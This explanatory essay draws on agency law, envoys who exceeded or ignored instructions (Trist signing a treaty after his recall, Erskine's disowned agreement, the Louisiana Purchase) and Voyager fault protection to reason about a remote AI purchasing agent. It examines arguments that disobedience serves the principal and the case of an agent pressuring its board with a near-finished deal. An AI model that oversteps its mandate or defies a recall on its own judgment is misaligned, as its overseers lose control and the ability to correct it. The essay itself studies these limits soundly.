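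The basic rule, § 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), is that an agent must reasonably believe, when acting, that the principal wants the act done. That belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has communicated in words or conduct. Under § 2.02, authority covers what the principal expressly asked for or implied, and the steps needed to achieve the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, introduces this section with the example of someone asked to fix a car's brakes. That request naturally covers choosing a socket and probably buying parts, but not founding a laboratory to invent better brakes.

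Instructions can be unclear as well as old. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), an English merchant asked agents in Mauritius to buy 500 tons of sugar within a price limit, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons within the limit, which they shipped. The merchant refused the cargo, but the House of Lords held that the order could mean either a single shipment of about 500 tons or several smaller ones. Since the agents had honestly adopted a reasonable meaning, the merchant had to accept the sugar.

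The English courts later limited this protection. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal observed that an agent who sees an obvious ambiguity may need to ask about it before acting, if there is time. An agent with a 20-day lag can therefore rely on its own reading in cases where an agent with a telephone would need to ask.

Authority can also end without any message. Under § 3.09, it terminates when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer assent, even if the agent carelessly misses the signs.

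Together, these sections mean that a prediction about what the principal wants can end an agent's authority, but even a confident prediction cannot create it. If the charity's agent has good reason to think that the charity no longer wants diesel, its authority to buy diesel ends. If it has equally good reason to think that the charity now wants solar, it still has no authority to buy solar panels, unless the original instruction can reasonably be read to allow it. Section 2.01 requires both a belief about what the principal wants and a communication from the principal that supports that belief, and the charity has communicated nothing about solar.

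This division is sensible. If an agent stops by mistake, the charity may lose time and a good price, but it still has its money and can restart the work, whereas an agent that buys solar panels by mistake has spent the money on something nobody asked for. Stopping can also do harm, since a clinic that loses power because its generator never arrived may suffer more than one with the wrong equipment. The law makes an exception for emergencies, described below.

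### Why a change of mind needs notice

A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, but under § 3.10 of the Restatement, the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Under § 3.07, a human principal's death likewise ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Notice covers both what the agent knows and what it has reason to know, so an agent cannot keep its authority by leaving letters unopened.

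The old common law ended an agent's authority the moment the principal died, whether or not anyone had heard. In *Smout v Ilbery* (1842), a man had sailed for China and died there, and the news took months to reach England. In the meantime, his wife went on buying meat on his credit. The court held that she did not have to pay for what the butcher supplied before the news arrived, because she had done nothing wrong and knew no more than the butcher did. Under an earlier case, *Blades v Free* (1829), the husband's estate was not liable either, so the butcher bore the loss.

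A notice rule puts this loss on the principal's side instead. Principals know when they have changed their minds and can usually send a message to say so. An agent cannot obey an order that has not arrived, and a supplier cannot deal safely with an agent whose authority might have ended that morning without notice. This reasoning is weaker when the principal has died and cannot send a message, but the estate can still spread the news more easily than each supplier can check.

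Suppliers have further protection. Under § 3.11, an agent who has lost actual authority may keep "apparent authority" for as long as third parties can reasonably believe that nothing has changed. DeMott likewise explains that a principal's original consent can still bind the principal to later deals it would by then rather avoid. So even if the clinic agent should have stopped, the charity may have to pay for generators that a supplier sold in good faith.

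Under § 3.07, when a principal that is not an individual, such as a charity, ceases to exist or begins a process that will end its existence, the agent's authority terminates except as other law provides. The section does not mention notice in this case, although it requires notice when an individual principal dies. An agent that has not heard of the change may therefore have less protection when working for a charity than when working for a person.

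Under § 3.08, a principal can also use a written document to keep an agent's authority in force after the principal loses mental capacity, or to bring it into effect at that point, much as people use advance medical directives for treatment.

### Emergencies out of reach

An agent who goes beyond the mandate usually has to hope for ratification. English law recognizes an exception called agency of necessity, which grew out of cases about ships' captains who had to sell or pledge cargo in distant ports. The agent has authority to take emergency action if four conditions hold:

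1. The agent cannot practicably get instructions from the principal in time.
2. The action is necessary to protect the principal's property or interests.
3. The agent acts in good faith for the principal's benefit.
4. The action is reasonable in the circumstances.

Two cases show how strictly judges apply these conditions. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company was carrying tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. Bad weather held up the ship, and then a strike by railway workers delayed unloading at Weymouth. Some of the tomatoes were going bad, so the company sold the load locally. The court rejected the company's defence of necessity because it could have contacted the owner when the ship came in and had not done so.

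In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), London dealers had sold furs to a merchant in Bucharest, who had paid most of the price when the German occupation of Romania made communication impossible. The dealers later sold the furs to other buyers. After the war, the merchant asked for his goods. Mr Justice McCardie was willing to extend agency of necessity beyond ships and carriers but found none here, because furs keep well in storage and there was no need to sell them. He also found that the dealers had not acted in good faith, since prices had risen and they wanted the profit.

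American law had a similar rule in § 47 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency*. If an unforeseen situation arose and the agent could not practicably reach the principal, the agent could do what seemed reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss to interests in the agent's care. Both rules require an urgent threat of loss as well as a lack of contact, which excludes most improvements an agent might think of while its principal is away.

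### Doubled prices, solar panels and a new director

Suppose for now that the clinic agent is a human employee at the depot. If fuel prices double, the employee can read the instruction in light of its purpose and may reasonably choose more efficient generators, or buy first for clinics that use little fuel. If the price rises so far that the clinics could not run the generators at all, the employee should probably conclude that the charity would no longer assent to new orders, and § 3.09 would end the authority to place them. Neither case permits a switch to solar. Agency of necessity does not permit it either, because unspent money can be kept at least as safely as furs. If floodwater were about to ruin 12 generators at the depot and the link was down, agency of necessity would allow the employee to hire trucks to move them.

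A trustee in the same situation would go to court. If the clinics could still use diesel, but at a higher cost than solar, the cy-près question would resemble the one in Buck, though § 412 might allow changes to administrative terms that had become wasteful. If nobody could afford to run the generators, the trustee would have a much stronger case for deviation, and the court could approve solar panels. Agency law does not give the employee this remedy, so the employee must wait for the charity.

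If the board votes for solar and nobody tells the depot, the employee may go on buying diesel, because the vote does not revoke the employee's authority until the employee has notice of it. Old minutes in which one member praised solar would not amount to notice, because boards discuss many things they never do. A press release announcing that the charity had stopped buying diesel would give the employee good reason to stop, whether a court called it notice of revocation or a change in circumstances. Under an irrevocable trust, the donor's later preference for solar would not matter, even if the donor told the trustee about it repeatedly.

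A new director changes the least, because the charity's instruction still stands. Under § 8.09, agents must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". The employee therefore needs evidence that the charity has designated the new director, and should stop taking orders from the old one on learning that they have left. If the charity has begun to dissolve, the employee's authority probably ends under § 3.07 before the employee hears about it. In a merger, the employee's authority depends on whether the law transfers the old charity's contracts and powers to the new one.

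### What an AI agent lacks

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, and an official comment treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, which means they have no authority that could lapse. If an AI system keeps ordering generators past the point where a human employee should have stopped, a court may treat the orders as the charity's own. The rules above are still useful as a guide to how such a system should behave, but some of them depend on features of human agents that AI agents lack.

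One difference is that human agents can lose money. The railway in *Springer* had to pay damages, which gave other carriers a reason to contact the owner first. An AI system owns nothing and cannot pay. Damages can still influence the companies that build and deploy it, but those companies are not present when the system has to decide. Kolt argues more broadly that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt's proposed remedies include new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to assign liability for what they do.

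Loyalty is harder to transfer to AI agents. According to DeMott, American law recognizes no agency relationship without a duty of loyalty. Judges assess loyalty partly from motives they understand, as McCardie did when the fur dealers sold into a rising market. An AI agent has no use for such a profit, but it may still favor certain suppliers or conclusions because of how a developer trained it, without any sign a judge would recognize as greed. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a related point in the title of a 2024 article that Kolt cites, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. If a system has no intentions, or none that anyone can establish, a test of good faith gives little protection, and a court would have to judge its conduct by outward standards such as whether a purchase was reasonable.

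The idea of notice also changes when the agent can read everything. Nobody expects a depot employee to have studied ten years of board minutes, but an AI agent may have all of them in its files. If it has "reason to know" whatever they contain, a single remark in them might end its authority. The charity could avoid this by specifying in the mandate which messages count as notice and who may send them. It could also list the events that should make the agent stop, instead of relying on the agent to decide what it "should reasonably conclude". Clear terms matter more when thousands of organizations use the same model, because wrongly inferring that a principal has changed its mind could then stop thousands of projects on the same day instead of one.

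Finally, an AI agent may need an answer sooner than any court could give one. Pulitzer's sons had about three months of reserves. The company signed the contract of sale on January 31, 1931, the sons were in court by late February, and Foley ruled within days. That is very fast for a court but too slow for an agent that will finish its work overnight. Appeals take even longer. The New York Appellate Division's *In re the Judicial Settlement of the Account of Proceedings of Pulitzer* (1932) affirmed the result in December 1932, long after the *World* had closed.

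The charity can, however, name a stand-in when it writes the mandate, as a settlor can name an independent third party in a trust. Oregon's conditions suggest that the stand-in should have no stake in the purchase and that the clinics should have some say in a major change. An employee of the diesel supplier would be a bad choice, and so would a second copy of the same AI model, which might well share the first one's mistakes.

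The stand-in's job can be small. Foley decided that the trustees had the power to sell but refused to approve the buyer, price or terms, and left responsibility for those with the company's directors. The charity's stand-in could likewise decide whether the agent may consider solar and leave the agent to compare the panels. That decision might take a ten-minute phone call.

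## Envoys with slow mail: discretion and later approval

Before the telegraph, every government with ambassadors overseas had the charity's problem. A dispatch could take eight weeks to cross the Atlantic under sail, so an envoy who asked for new instructions might wait four months for them. By then the other side might have withdrawn its offer or gone to war. Governments therefore let envoys agree to terms on the spot and decided later whether to accept them.

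### Signing now, deciding later

An envoy traditionally carried two kinds of document. Full powers showed the other side that the envoy could speak for the state. Instructions were private and set out the government's aims, its price limit and the concessions it would make. The other side could therefore check whom the envoy represented without learning what terms the envoy could accept.

Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a person represents a state in making a treaty by producing full powers, a document authorizing them to do so. They don't need this document if the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that those states intended to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need full powers to make a treaty. An ambassador can settle the wording of a treaty with the host country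 without them, but this exemption doesn't cover binding the state.

Under Article 8, the acts of a person without such authority have no legal effect unless the state later confirms them. Article 47 covers an envoy who has authority but ignores a specific restriction on it. The state cannot use that breach to escape the treaty unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before the envoy consented on its behalf.

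If the same rules governed the clinic charity, an order for solar panels would bind nobody until the charity approved it, unless something showed that the agent had authority to place it. But if the charity had given the agent general authority to buy and privately told it to spend no more than $1 million, the charity could not use that limit to get out of a contract with a supplier who did not know about it.

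An envoy who is unsure of the government's wishes can sign *ad referendum*, meaning "subject to referring back". Under Article 12, the signature counts as a full one if the state confirms it. Ratification is a more formal second step, in which a state that has already signed declares its consent to the treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Convention drew, explains that a state can reserve the right to ratify by agreement, in the envoy's full powers, or by having the envoy sign "subject to ratification". In each case the other side must have agreed to this condition or had notice of it.

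Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

### Peace without France

In 1781, the American Congress told its peace commissioners to undertake nothing without France's knowledge and "ultimately to govern yourselves by their advice and opinion". On November 30, 1782, Benjamin Franklin, John Adams and John Jay signed preliminary terms with Britain without consulting the French foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes. The final treaty of September 1783 recognized American independence and gave the new country land as far west as the Mississippi.

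The commissioners had little reason to think their instructions were out of date. Since Congress wrote them, Britain had lost an army at Yorktown in October 1781, and a new ministry in London wanted peace. But Congress had known about Yorktown for a year and had left the instructions in place. The commissioners did, however, think the instructions were wrong. France had promised Spain to fight on until Spain recovered Gibraltar, and Jay and Adams did not want Americans to keep fighting for a territory in which they had no interest.

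The act was still reversible, at least formally, because the preliminary terms would take effect only when Britain and France also made peace, and Congress had to ratify the final treaty. Some members objected to the envoys' treatment of France, an ally, but Congress approved the result.

Historians disagree about how disobedient the commissioners were. In *A Roundtable on Seth Jacobs, Rogue Diplomats* (Walcher, Chervinsky and colleagues, 2021), Kathryn Statler points out that France was also negotiating privately with Britain. She argues that Vergennes opposed a separate peace but not separate talks, and that Franklin kept him informed of the talks. If she is right, the commissioners violated the wording of their instructions but did little harm to the alliance those instructions protected.

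### A larger purchase than anyone had ordered

Robert Livingston, the American minister in Paris, and James Monroe, who joined him in April 1803, had instructions to buy New Orleans and as much of the Floridas as possible. They could spend about $11.5 million. Napoleon instead offered them all of Louisiana, which stretched from the Mississippi to the Rocky Mountains, for $15 million. They accepted, although the deal did not include the Floridas.

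Here the facts had changed, because nobody in Washington had expected such an offer, but President Jefferson still mainly wanted secure use of the Mississippi and its port. The envoys knew that they were exceeding their instructions and that Napoleon might change his mind before they could get an answer. They did not know whether Jefferson would approve, and their report home was almost apologetic. He had promised to economize, and the Constitution, which he read strictly, did not expressly allow a president to buy land.

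Two reviewers in the roundtable say that Livingston and Monroe exceeded their instructions rather than disobeyed them. Jacobs replies that this is a distinction without a difference. But the difference is important to an agent deciding what to do, because an agent that meets an unforeseen opportunity can at least argue that its principal has not already rejected it. Congress had considered a negotiation without France and ruled it out, whereas Jefferson had never considered buying Louisiana.

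The treaty still needed ratification, which came within days when Congress met in emergency session that October. Before then, Monroe had been confident enough to offer France a $2 million down payment. If France had taken the money and the Senate had refused the treaty, the United States would have had to ask France to return it.

### The agreement London disowned

David Erskine, Britain's minister in Washington, tried something similar in 1809 and failed. Britain's Orders in Council restricted neutral countries' trade with Napoleon's Europe, and the United States had retaliated by restricting its own trade with Britain. On January 23, the foreign secretary, George Canning, wrote to Erskine that Britain would withdraw the orders on three conditions:

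1. The Americans must reopen trade with Britain while keeping it closed to France.
2. They must give up any claim to a wartime trade with enemy colonies that those colonies' rulers did not allow in peacetime.
3. They must recognize the Royal Navy's right to seize American ships that broke the ban on trade with France.

The letter reached Erskine 74 days after its date, on April 7. By then the Americans had a new president, James Madison, and a new trade law. Erskine decided that they would never formally accept the second and third conditions, but that their own law gave Britain much the same result. On April 18 and 19, he exchanged short notes with the secretary of state, promising that Britain would withdraw the orders on June 10 if Madison reopened trade. Canning had allowed him to show the Americans his instructions, but he did not, and Madison did not ask to see them or any special powers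 to make the agreement.

Canning received the notes on May 22 and disowned them within days. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Earl of Liverpool told the Lords that Erskine had acted "in direct contradiction to his instructions". Erskine replied that he had thought the government cared about the result, and that he would have followed the conditions exactly if he had known it insisted on them in a particular form.

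Erskine guessed correctly that his government would compromise, but he overestimated how far it would go. Canning later admitted that the third condition could hardly have gone into a treaty and that he would have been content to see the Americans reject it. On April 26, a week after Erskine made his promise, the government also replaced the main order with a narrower blockade. But Erskine could not have known that, and the new blockade still covered Holland, which his agreement would have opened to American ships.

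The government could cancel the promise, but it could not undo everything people had done because of it. The French minister in Washington estimated that 1,200 ships had left American ports. Liverpool promised to exempt ships that had sailed in reliance on the agreement, and an order protected those that left for Holland before July 20. Madison restored the ban on British trade in August. Relations worsened, and the two countries were at war three years later.

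Much of the harm came from choosing June 10 as the date to reopen trade. Erskine's report took 33 days to reach London, and a reply would need at least another month, so trade was bound to reopen before anyone in Washington knew whether London agreed. An August date would have left time for the refusal to arrive. Madison could also have protected himself by asking for full powers. Under modern rules, an ambassador's position alone would not have given Erskine authority to bind Britain.

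### The envoy who ignored his recall

Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, went to Mexico in 1847 to negotiate an end to the Mexican War. President Polk wanted the Rio Grande as the border of Texas, along with Upper California and New Mexico, and allowed Trist to offer up to $30 million. American troops took Mexico City in September. Polk then recalled Trist because, according to the encyclopedia article *Nicholas Philip Trist*, he feared that Trist's presence would make the United States look too eager for peace. The recall letter reached Trist on November 16. On December 3, he nevertheless told the Mexican leaders he was ready to negotiate, and on February 2, 1848, he signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo.

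The treaty met all of Polk's original demands and cost $15 million, half of what Trist could have offered. But the capture of Mexico City had made Polk want more land, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*. Trist believed that the facts had changed too, because a moderate Mexican faction was now willing to sign. He told his wife that this was "the very last chance", and he expected a long guerrilla war if he went home.

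Trist probably understood Mexican politics better than Polk, whose information was weeks old. But Trist knew his original instructions no longer held, because he had the letter ending his mission. He argued that Polk had sent it without knowing how close peace was. That was a good reason to write to Polk at once, and perhaps to delay his departure, but it did not restore his authority.

Polk could legally have rejected the treaty. The Mexican negotiators knew about the recall, and under what is now Article 8, the signature of an envoy without authority has no legal effect until the state confirms it. But rejection would have been politically difficult because the war was unpopular, it was an election year, and Polk had set the terms himself. He sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it with amendments on March 10. Polk told the senators that four of Trist's letters, written between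 December 29 and January 25, had arrived only after he submitted the treaty. He therefore had to decide on it before he had read all of Trist's explanations.

Trist lost his job and struggled for money for much of his life.

### "I obey but do not carry out"

Spanish officials in the Americas had a recognized way to tell the king that an order rested on bad information. They could declare *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not carry out". The historian John Leddy Phelan, in *Authority and Flexibility in the Spanish Imperial Bureaucracy*, explains the two halves of the formula. By obeying, the official acknowledged the king's right to command and assumed that a properly informed king would want no injustice. By not carrying out the order, the official took responsibility for postponing it until the king knew the local facts.

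The 1680 compilation of Spain's laws for the Americas told officials not to execute orders obtained through false or incomplete statements, and to report their reasons at the first opportunity. The formula allowed them to suspend an order but, as in agency law, not to replace it with one they preferred.

The New Laws of 1542 show how an official's discretion could matter. Charles V wanted to phase out the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a Spanish settler to labor or tribute from Indigenous people. The laws would end each grant when its holder died. In Mexico, the royal official sent to enforce them suspended the most disputed parts while the settlers appealed to Spain. In Peru, the viceroy insisted on enforcing them. The settlers rebelled and killed him in battle in January 1546. Charles had already repealed the rule on inheritance, but the news did not reach Peru in time to help.

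Suspension kept the peace in Mexico and gave Charles a chance to reconsider. It also preserved a system of forced labor, which harmed the people the New Laws were supposed to protect. A principal who relies on reports from a distance hears mostly from people who can get a message through. The settlers could send delegates to Spain and influence the officials who decided what to report, while the Indigenous workers had far less ability to do either.

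### What the telegraph changed

David Paull Nickles finds in *Under the Wire* (2003) that faster communication by telegraph helped foreign ministries centralize decisions that envoys had once made for themselves. The change was uneven because cables were expensive, operators garbled them, and governments worried about spies. Disputes also developed faster, which encouraged statesmen to decide while they were angry and gave public opinion less time to cool.

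Jacobs doubts that distance was the main cause of disobedience. In his reply to the reviewers in Walcher and colleagues, he notes that European envoys in the United States faced the same distance and disobeyed far less often. Some did disobey, including Erskine. Jacobs also points to Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon in 1963, who exchanged thousands of cables with Washington in the weeks before the coup against South Vietnam's president. Lodge still ignored at least five orders to meet the president and encouraged the generals who overthrew him.

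Jacobs's explanation is that many American envoys were rich or famous amateurs who did not depend on the government for a career and saw themselves as policymakers. This fits Lodge and Livingston well, but not Trist, who needed his salary. As Brian Etheridge observes in the same roundtable, the explanation is also hard to test without a count of how often each country's envoys obeyed. The evidence suggests that slow mail gives envoys more occasions to depart from instructions and a better excuse for doing so, but that their willingness to depart from them has other causes. Faster communication lets a principal correct an agent sooner, provided that the agent accepts correction.

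### Does discretion serve the principal?

Jacobs writes in *Rogue Diplomats* that the United States profited from its envoys' disobedience in nearly every case he studied, with "one infamous exception", Joseph Kennedy, who courted Nazi officials as ambassador in London. The general argument is that an envoy on the spot knows more than a government weeks away and can accept an offer before it lapses.

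Jacobs's cases are a poor test of this argument because he chose most of them for their good results. His introduction mentions others that look worse. When President Jackson recalled Anthony Butler from Mexico in 1834, Butler ignored the order and stayed for two years, repeatedly trying to buy Texas without authority. Elijah Hise was sent to negotiate trade treaties with Guatemala and El Salvador but instead signed a treaty for a canal or railway through Nicaragua. Few people remember Butler, although he responded to his recall much like Trist did. An envoy deciding whether to ignore a recall cannot know whether his decision will turn out as Trist's did or as Butler's did.

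Success also depends on when one measures it. Lindsay Chervinsky points out in the roundtable that the land Trist won reopened the American dispute over slavery and helped cause the Civil War.

Envoys also had their own interests. Livingston and Monroe each hoped his work in Paris would lead to high office, and they competed for credit for the Louisiana Purchase. Trist's motives are harder to classify. According to *Antecedentes*, a Mexican history, he disobeyed because he found his instructions too harsh on Mexico. That reflects well on him, but Polk had sent him to represent the United States.

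Such interests affect how people read events, and someone who already wants to drop a commitment will easily believe that circumstances have changed. In 1793, after the French executed Louis XVI, Alexander Hamilton argued that America's alliance with France had ended because the king who made it was dead. The argument was convenient, since many Americans had wanted to escape the alliance for years, but President Washington rejected it.

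The modern law of treaties guards against this. Article 62 of the United Nations convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the parties had not foreseen the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty. Before withdrawing, it must also tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, and normally give them at least three months to object, under Article 65.

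Later approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it protects the principal only from steps that can be held back until the principal decides. Monroe would have made his down payment, and Erskine's ships would have sailed, before approval could arrive. Even when every step is held back, the envoy has changed the principal's options. Polk could hold out for more land until Trist signed, but then had to choose between a finished peace and an unpopular war. An agent that brings its board a nearly complete solar deal puts similar pressure on it, even if the board remains free to say no.

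Strict obedience has also worked out badly. Peru's viceroy was killed after enforcing his orders. If Erskine had insisted on Canning's conditions, he would almost certainly have reached no agreement. Jacobs describes the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, telephoning Moscow before answering even the most harmless questions at a 1947 conference on European recovery. A government that controls its envoy so tightly gains little from sending one.

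These failures justify giving an agent some discretion, but they do not show that it should be able to make final commitments. Livingston and Monroe could have secured the same treaty without offering money in advance. Erskine could have told the Americans that he thought London would accept their terms and asked them to wait for an answer.

### What an AI agent could copy

The clinic agent could use an *ad referendum* agreement when it suspects that the charity now wants solar. It has no authority to buy panels, but it might ask a supplier to hold 40 of them at a fixed price, subject to the charity's approval. This lets the agent act on its guess about what the board wants without presenting it as the board's instruction. The reservation should cost nothing, or no more than the mandate allows the agent to spend on options, and it should lapse if the charity does not reply. The agent must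 also tell the supplier about the condition in writing, because a limit the supplier doesn't know about gives the charity little protection once the supplier has relied on the deal.

The agent should calculate the approval date from the lag. If messages take 20 days each way, a 30-day reservation would expire before a reply could arrive. A 60-day reservation might be enough, since it also leaves the board time to meet. If the supplier refuses to wait that long, the agent cannot make the commitment provisionally, which is a reason not to make it.

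Suspension is more useful when the agent doubts an order it already has. The agent could acknowledge the order to buy diesel, hold off on the part it thinks is mistaken, and immediately report its reasons and the evidence against them. The charity should say in advance which orders the agent may suspend and for how long. It could also say that the suspension ends if head office repeats the order after receiving the report, so that the agent cannot raise the same objection indefinitely.

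These devices worked for governments partly because the other side had its own reasons to respect them. Foreign ministries knew what ratification meant and expected to wait for it. A generator dealer in a small town may never have made a sale that depended on a distant board's approval, and may want a deposit. The charity would do well to agree terms with its regular suppliers before it sends the agent, while it can still answer their questions.

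## Silence, pausing and safe states: deep-space probes

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the engineers who run a space probe know almost to the second when its next scheduled message should arrive. If it doesn't arrive, they know something has gone wrong, whereas an envoy who heard nothing from home for two months could put it down to the weather. The engineers also have to decide, often years ahead, what the probe should do if their own messages stop reaching it.

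A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, and took roughly ten minutes in early December 2026. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has the longest signal delay of any working spacecraft. It passed one light-day from Earth on November 18, 2026, at 2:16 a.m. Pacific time by NASA's calculation. A command now takes 24 hours to reach it, and the reply takes another 24. The project's manager, Suzanne Dodd, says in Foust's *Light-day journey* (2026) that "we can't do anything fast".

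### Stored commands and fault protection

Engineers cannot direct a distant probe step by step, so they send it a list of timed commands, which its computer stores and runs. NASA's *The Voyager Uranus Travel Guide* describes the lists for Voyager 2's flyby of Uranus in January 1986, when the signal delay was 2 hours 45 minutes. One list could cover 30 days of distant observation but only two days around the closest approach, when the probe had far more to do and the commands nearly filled its memory.

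The engineers left some details open for as long as they could. They put the most time-critical observations in a block they could move by up to 12 minutes either way once they knew exactly when the probe would arrive. They planned to finish the instructions for photographing the moon Miranda only 30 hours before the probe carried them out. A principal who expects new information can do the same with any mandate by settling the general plan early and leaving the details until later.

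A deep-space probe must respond to some problems before a reply from Earth can arrive. About a tenth of the memory in Voyager's main computer holds fault protection, software that detects trouble and responds to it without instructions from Earth. According to *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of practice from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the main purpose of fault protection is to put the spacecraft in "a safe, commandable state", except during critical events. In this state, which engineers call safe mode, the probe typically stops its stored commands, switches off nonessential equipment, keeps itself powered and warm, and waits for instructions.

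Setting the threshold for this response is difficult. *Voyage to Jupiter*, by Morrison and Samz, describes how both Voyagers' computers overreacted to minor fluctuations in the months after launch, until engineers rewrote part of the programming. An agent that pauses at every hint that its instructions are out of date would be similarly frustrating to use.

A protective response can also break the communication link it is meant to preserve. In October 2024, engineers lost contact with Voyager 1 and suspected that fault protection had switched off its main transmitter. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* reports that the probe had switched to a much fainter transmitter, last used to communicate with Earth in 1981. Engineers sent a command on October 22 to check this and re-established contact two days later.

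### What silence means

If no command reaches a Voyager for a set period, its software treats the silence as a possible failure of the spacecraft's receiving equipment. Ludwig and Taylor explain the command-loss timer that triggers this response in *Voyager Telecommunications*. Engineers normally send a command each week to reset the timer. If it runs out, the software switches to spare equipment, one part after another, until a valid command gets through. It will run this procedure up to four times.

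If none of this works, the probe starts a backup mission stored in its memory. It keeps collecting data, recording some of it and transmitting to Earth until it stops working. Some proposals for corrigible AI would instead have a system go dormant if its principal vanished. Carrying on is reasonable for Voyager, because taking more measurements of interstellar space harms nobody and a dormant probe would be useless.

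Plans for silence can go out of date too. When the Voyagers' interstellar mission began in 1990, engineers stored a table for pointing each probe's antenna at Earth until 2025, when they expected the mission to end. Both probes were still running in late 2026.

Silence could have many other causes. A ground station might have broken down, or the people on Earth might have forgotten to send the weekly command or, in principle, abandoned the mission. The timer provides no evidence about what NASA wants. It responds only to the possibility of a fault on board, which is sensible because that is the only cause the probe can do something about.

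The clinic agent could use a similar rule if the charity promised to send a short message every week, even when it had no news. A steady 20-day lag would not require a longer timer, since messages sent a week apart would still arrive a week apart. But the timer should be long enough to allow for a missed message or two. If it runs out, the agent should check its modem, try another connection and contact the charity's stand-in before drawing any conclusion about the board's wishes.

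Engineers also have to interpret silence from the probe. In October 2026, they failed to detect Voyager 1's signal at two scheduled contacts a day apart. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that the signal returned after 48 hours, before the team had sent any commands to investigate. The probe had switched from one group of thrusters to another, but engineers were still looking for the cause of the silence.

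On November 14, the mission team learned of a different problem: the probe had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its carrier signal still arrived, which showed that the transmitter was working but not what the rest of the spacecraft was doing. Engineers were still diagnosing the fault on November 27, as Tangermann reports in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026), and a similar one in 2023 took until the following June to fix. The charity would likewise learn from an automatic "online" message that the clinic agent was running, but not what the agent was buying.

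Sometimes the principal causes the silence by mistake, as in July 2023, when engineers sent Voyager 2 a command that turned its antenna slightly away from Earth. Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause In Communications* (2023) describes a routine that NASA had built in for such cases. Several times a year, the probe finds the bright star Canopus, uses it to work out where Earth is, and points its antenna there again. The next reset was due on October 15, but engineers got a command through in early August by transmitting at high power.

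This routine works even if nobody knows what went wrong. The clinic agent could likewise return to a trusted set of contact details once a month, in case someone has sent it the wrong ones.

### Voyager 2 in April 1978

Voyager 2's command-loss timer once raised a false alarm that nearly ended the mission, and then helped to rescue it. At the time, the spacecraft's software switched to the backup receiver after seven days without a command, and switched back to the main receiver if the backup then received nothing for 12 hours.

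1. In early April 1978, seven days passed without a command. On April 5 or 6 (NASA's accounts differ), the software switched to the backup receiver.
2. The backup turned out to have a failed capacitor, which left it unable to follow changes in the frequency of the signal. The frequency was always changing because the Earth's rotation moved the transmitting antenna toward or away from the probe.
3. The main receiver came back on. Morrison and Samz imply that the 12-hour rule switched it on, whereas Ludwig and Taylor say that engineers did so by command. It received commands for about half an hour before an apparent power surge blew its fuses.
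4. Voyager 2 was now relying on a dead receiver, and no command could tell it to change to the other one. Engineers had to wait seven days for the timer to do so. They used the week to devise and rehearse a way of reaching the faulty backup.
5. On April 13, the timer ran out and the software selected the backup receiver, which gave the engineers a 12-hour window. At about 3:30 a.m. Pacific time, the station near Madrid sent a command to the probe, 474 million kilometers away. With a lag of almost 27 minutes, it took nearly an hour to learn that the command had worked. The engineers then sent nine hours of further commands.

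The first switch was apparently a mistake, since the main receiver could still take commands when it came back on. Engineers were busy that week with a sticking camera platform on Voyager 1, and nobody had sent Voyager 2 the command it needed. NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) traces the receiver's failure to screws that were too long, so it might have failed eventually even without the false alarm.

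A week later, the same rule gave the right result. The receiver really had failed, and only the timer could switch the probe to the other one. If the probe had started ignoring silence after the first mistake, it would have been lost. The false alarm was dangerous mainly because the backup had failed earlier without anyone noticing. If the clinic agent will turn to a stand-in when head office stops responding, the charity should occasionally check that the stand-in can be reached.

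Engineers soon prepared for the backup receiver to fail too. By October 1978, they had loaded simple automatic missions for Jupiter and Saturn, in which the camera platform would move through three positions instead of thousands. They never needed these missions. The signal had to be within 96 hertz of the right frequency, which a temperature change of a quarter of a degree Celsius could shift by 96 hertz, but Voyager 2 still went on to visit Uranus and Neptune with the damaged receiver.

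### When stopping loses everything

Safe mode is a poor choice if the probe will have only one chance to do something. NASA's Cassini probe reached Saturn on June 30, 2004, and had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to slow down enough to enter orbit. Radio signals took 84 minutes to travel between the probe and Earth. When engineers learned that the burn had started, only 12 minutes of it remained, and any command they sent in response would have arrived 72 minutes after it ended.

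If Cassini had stopped the burn and waited for instructions, it would have flown past Saturn with no way back. Its engineers had therefore programmed it to handle faults and continue. If the main engine had failed, for example, the software would have switched to the spare and resumed the burn.

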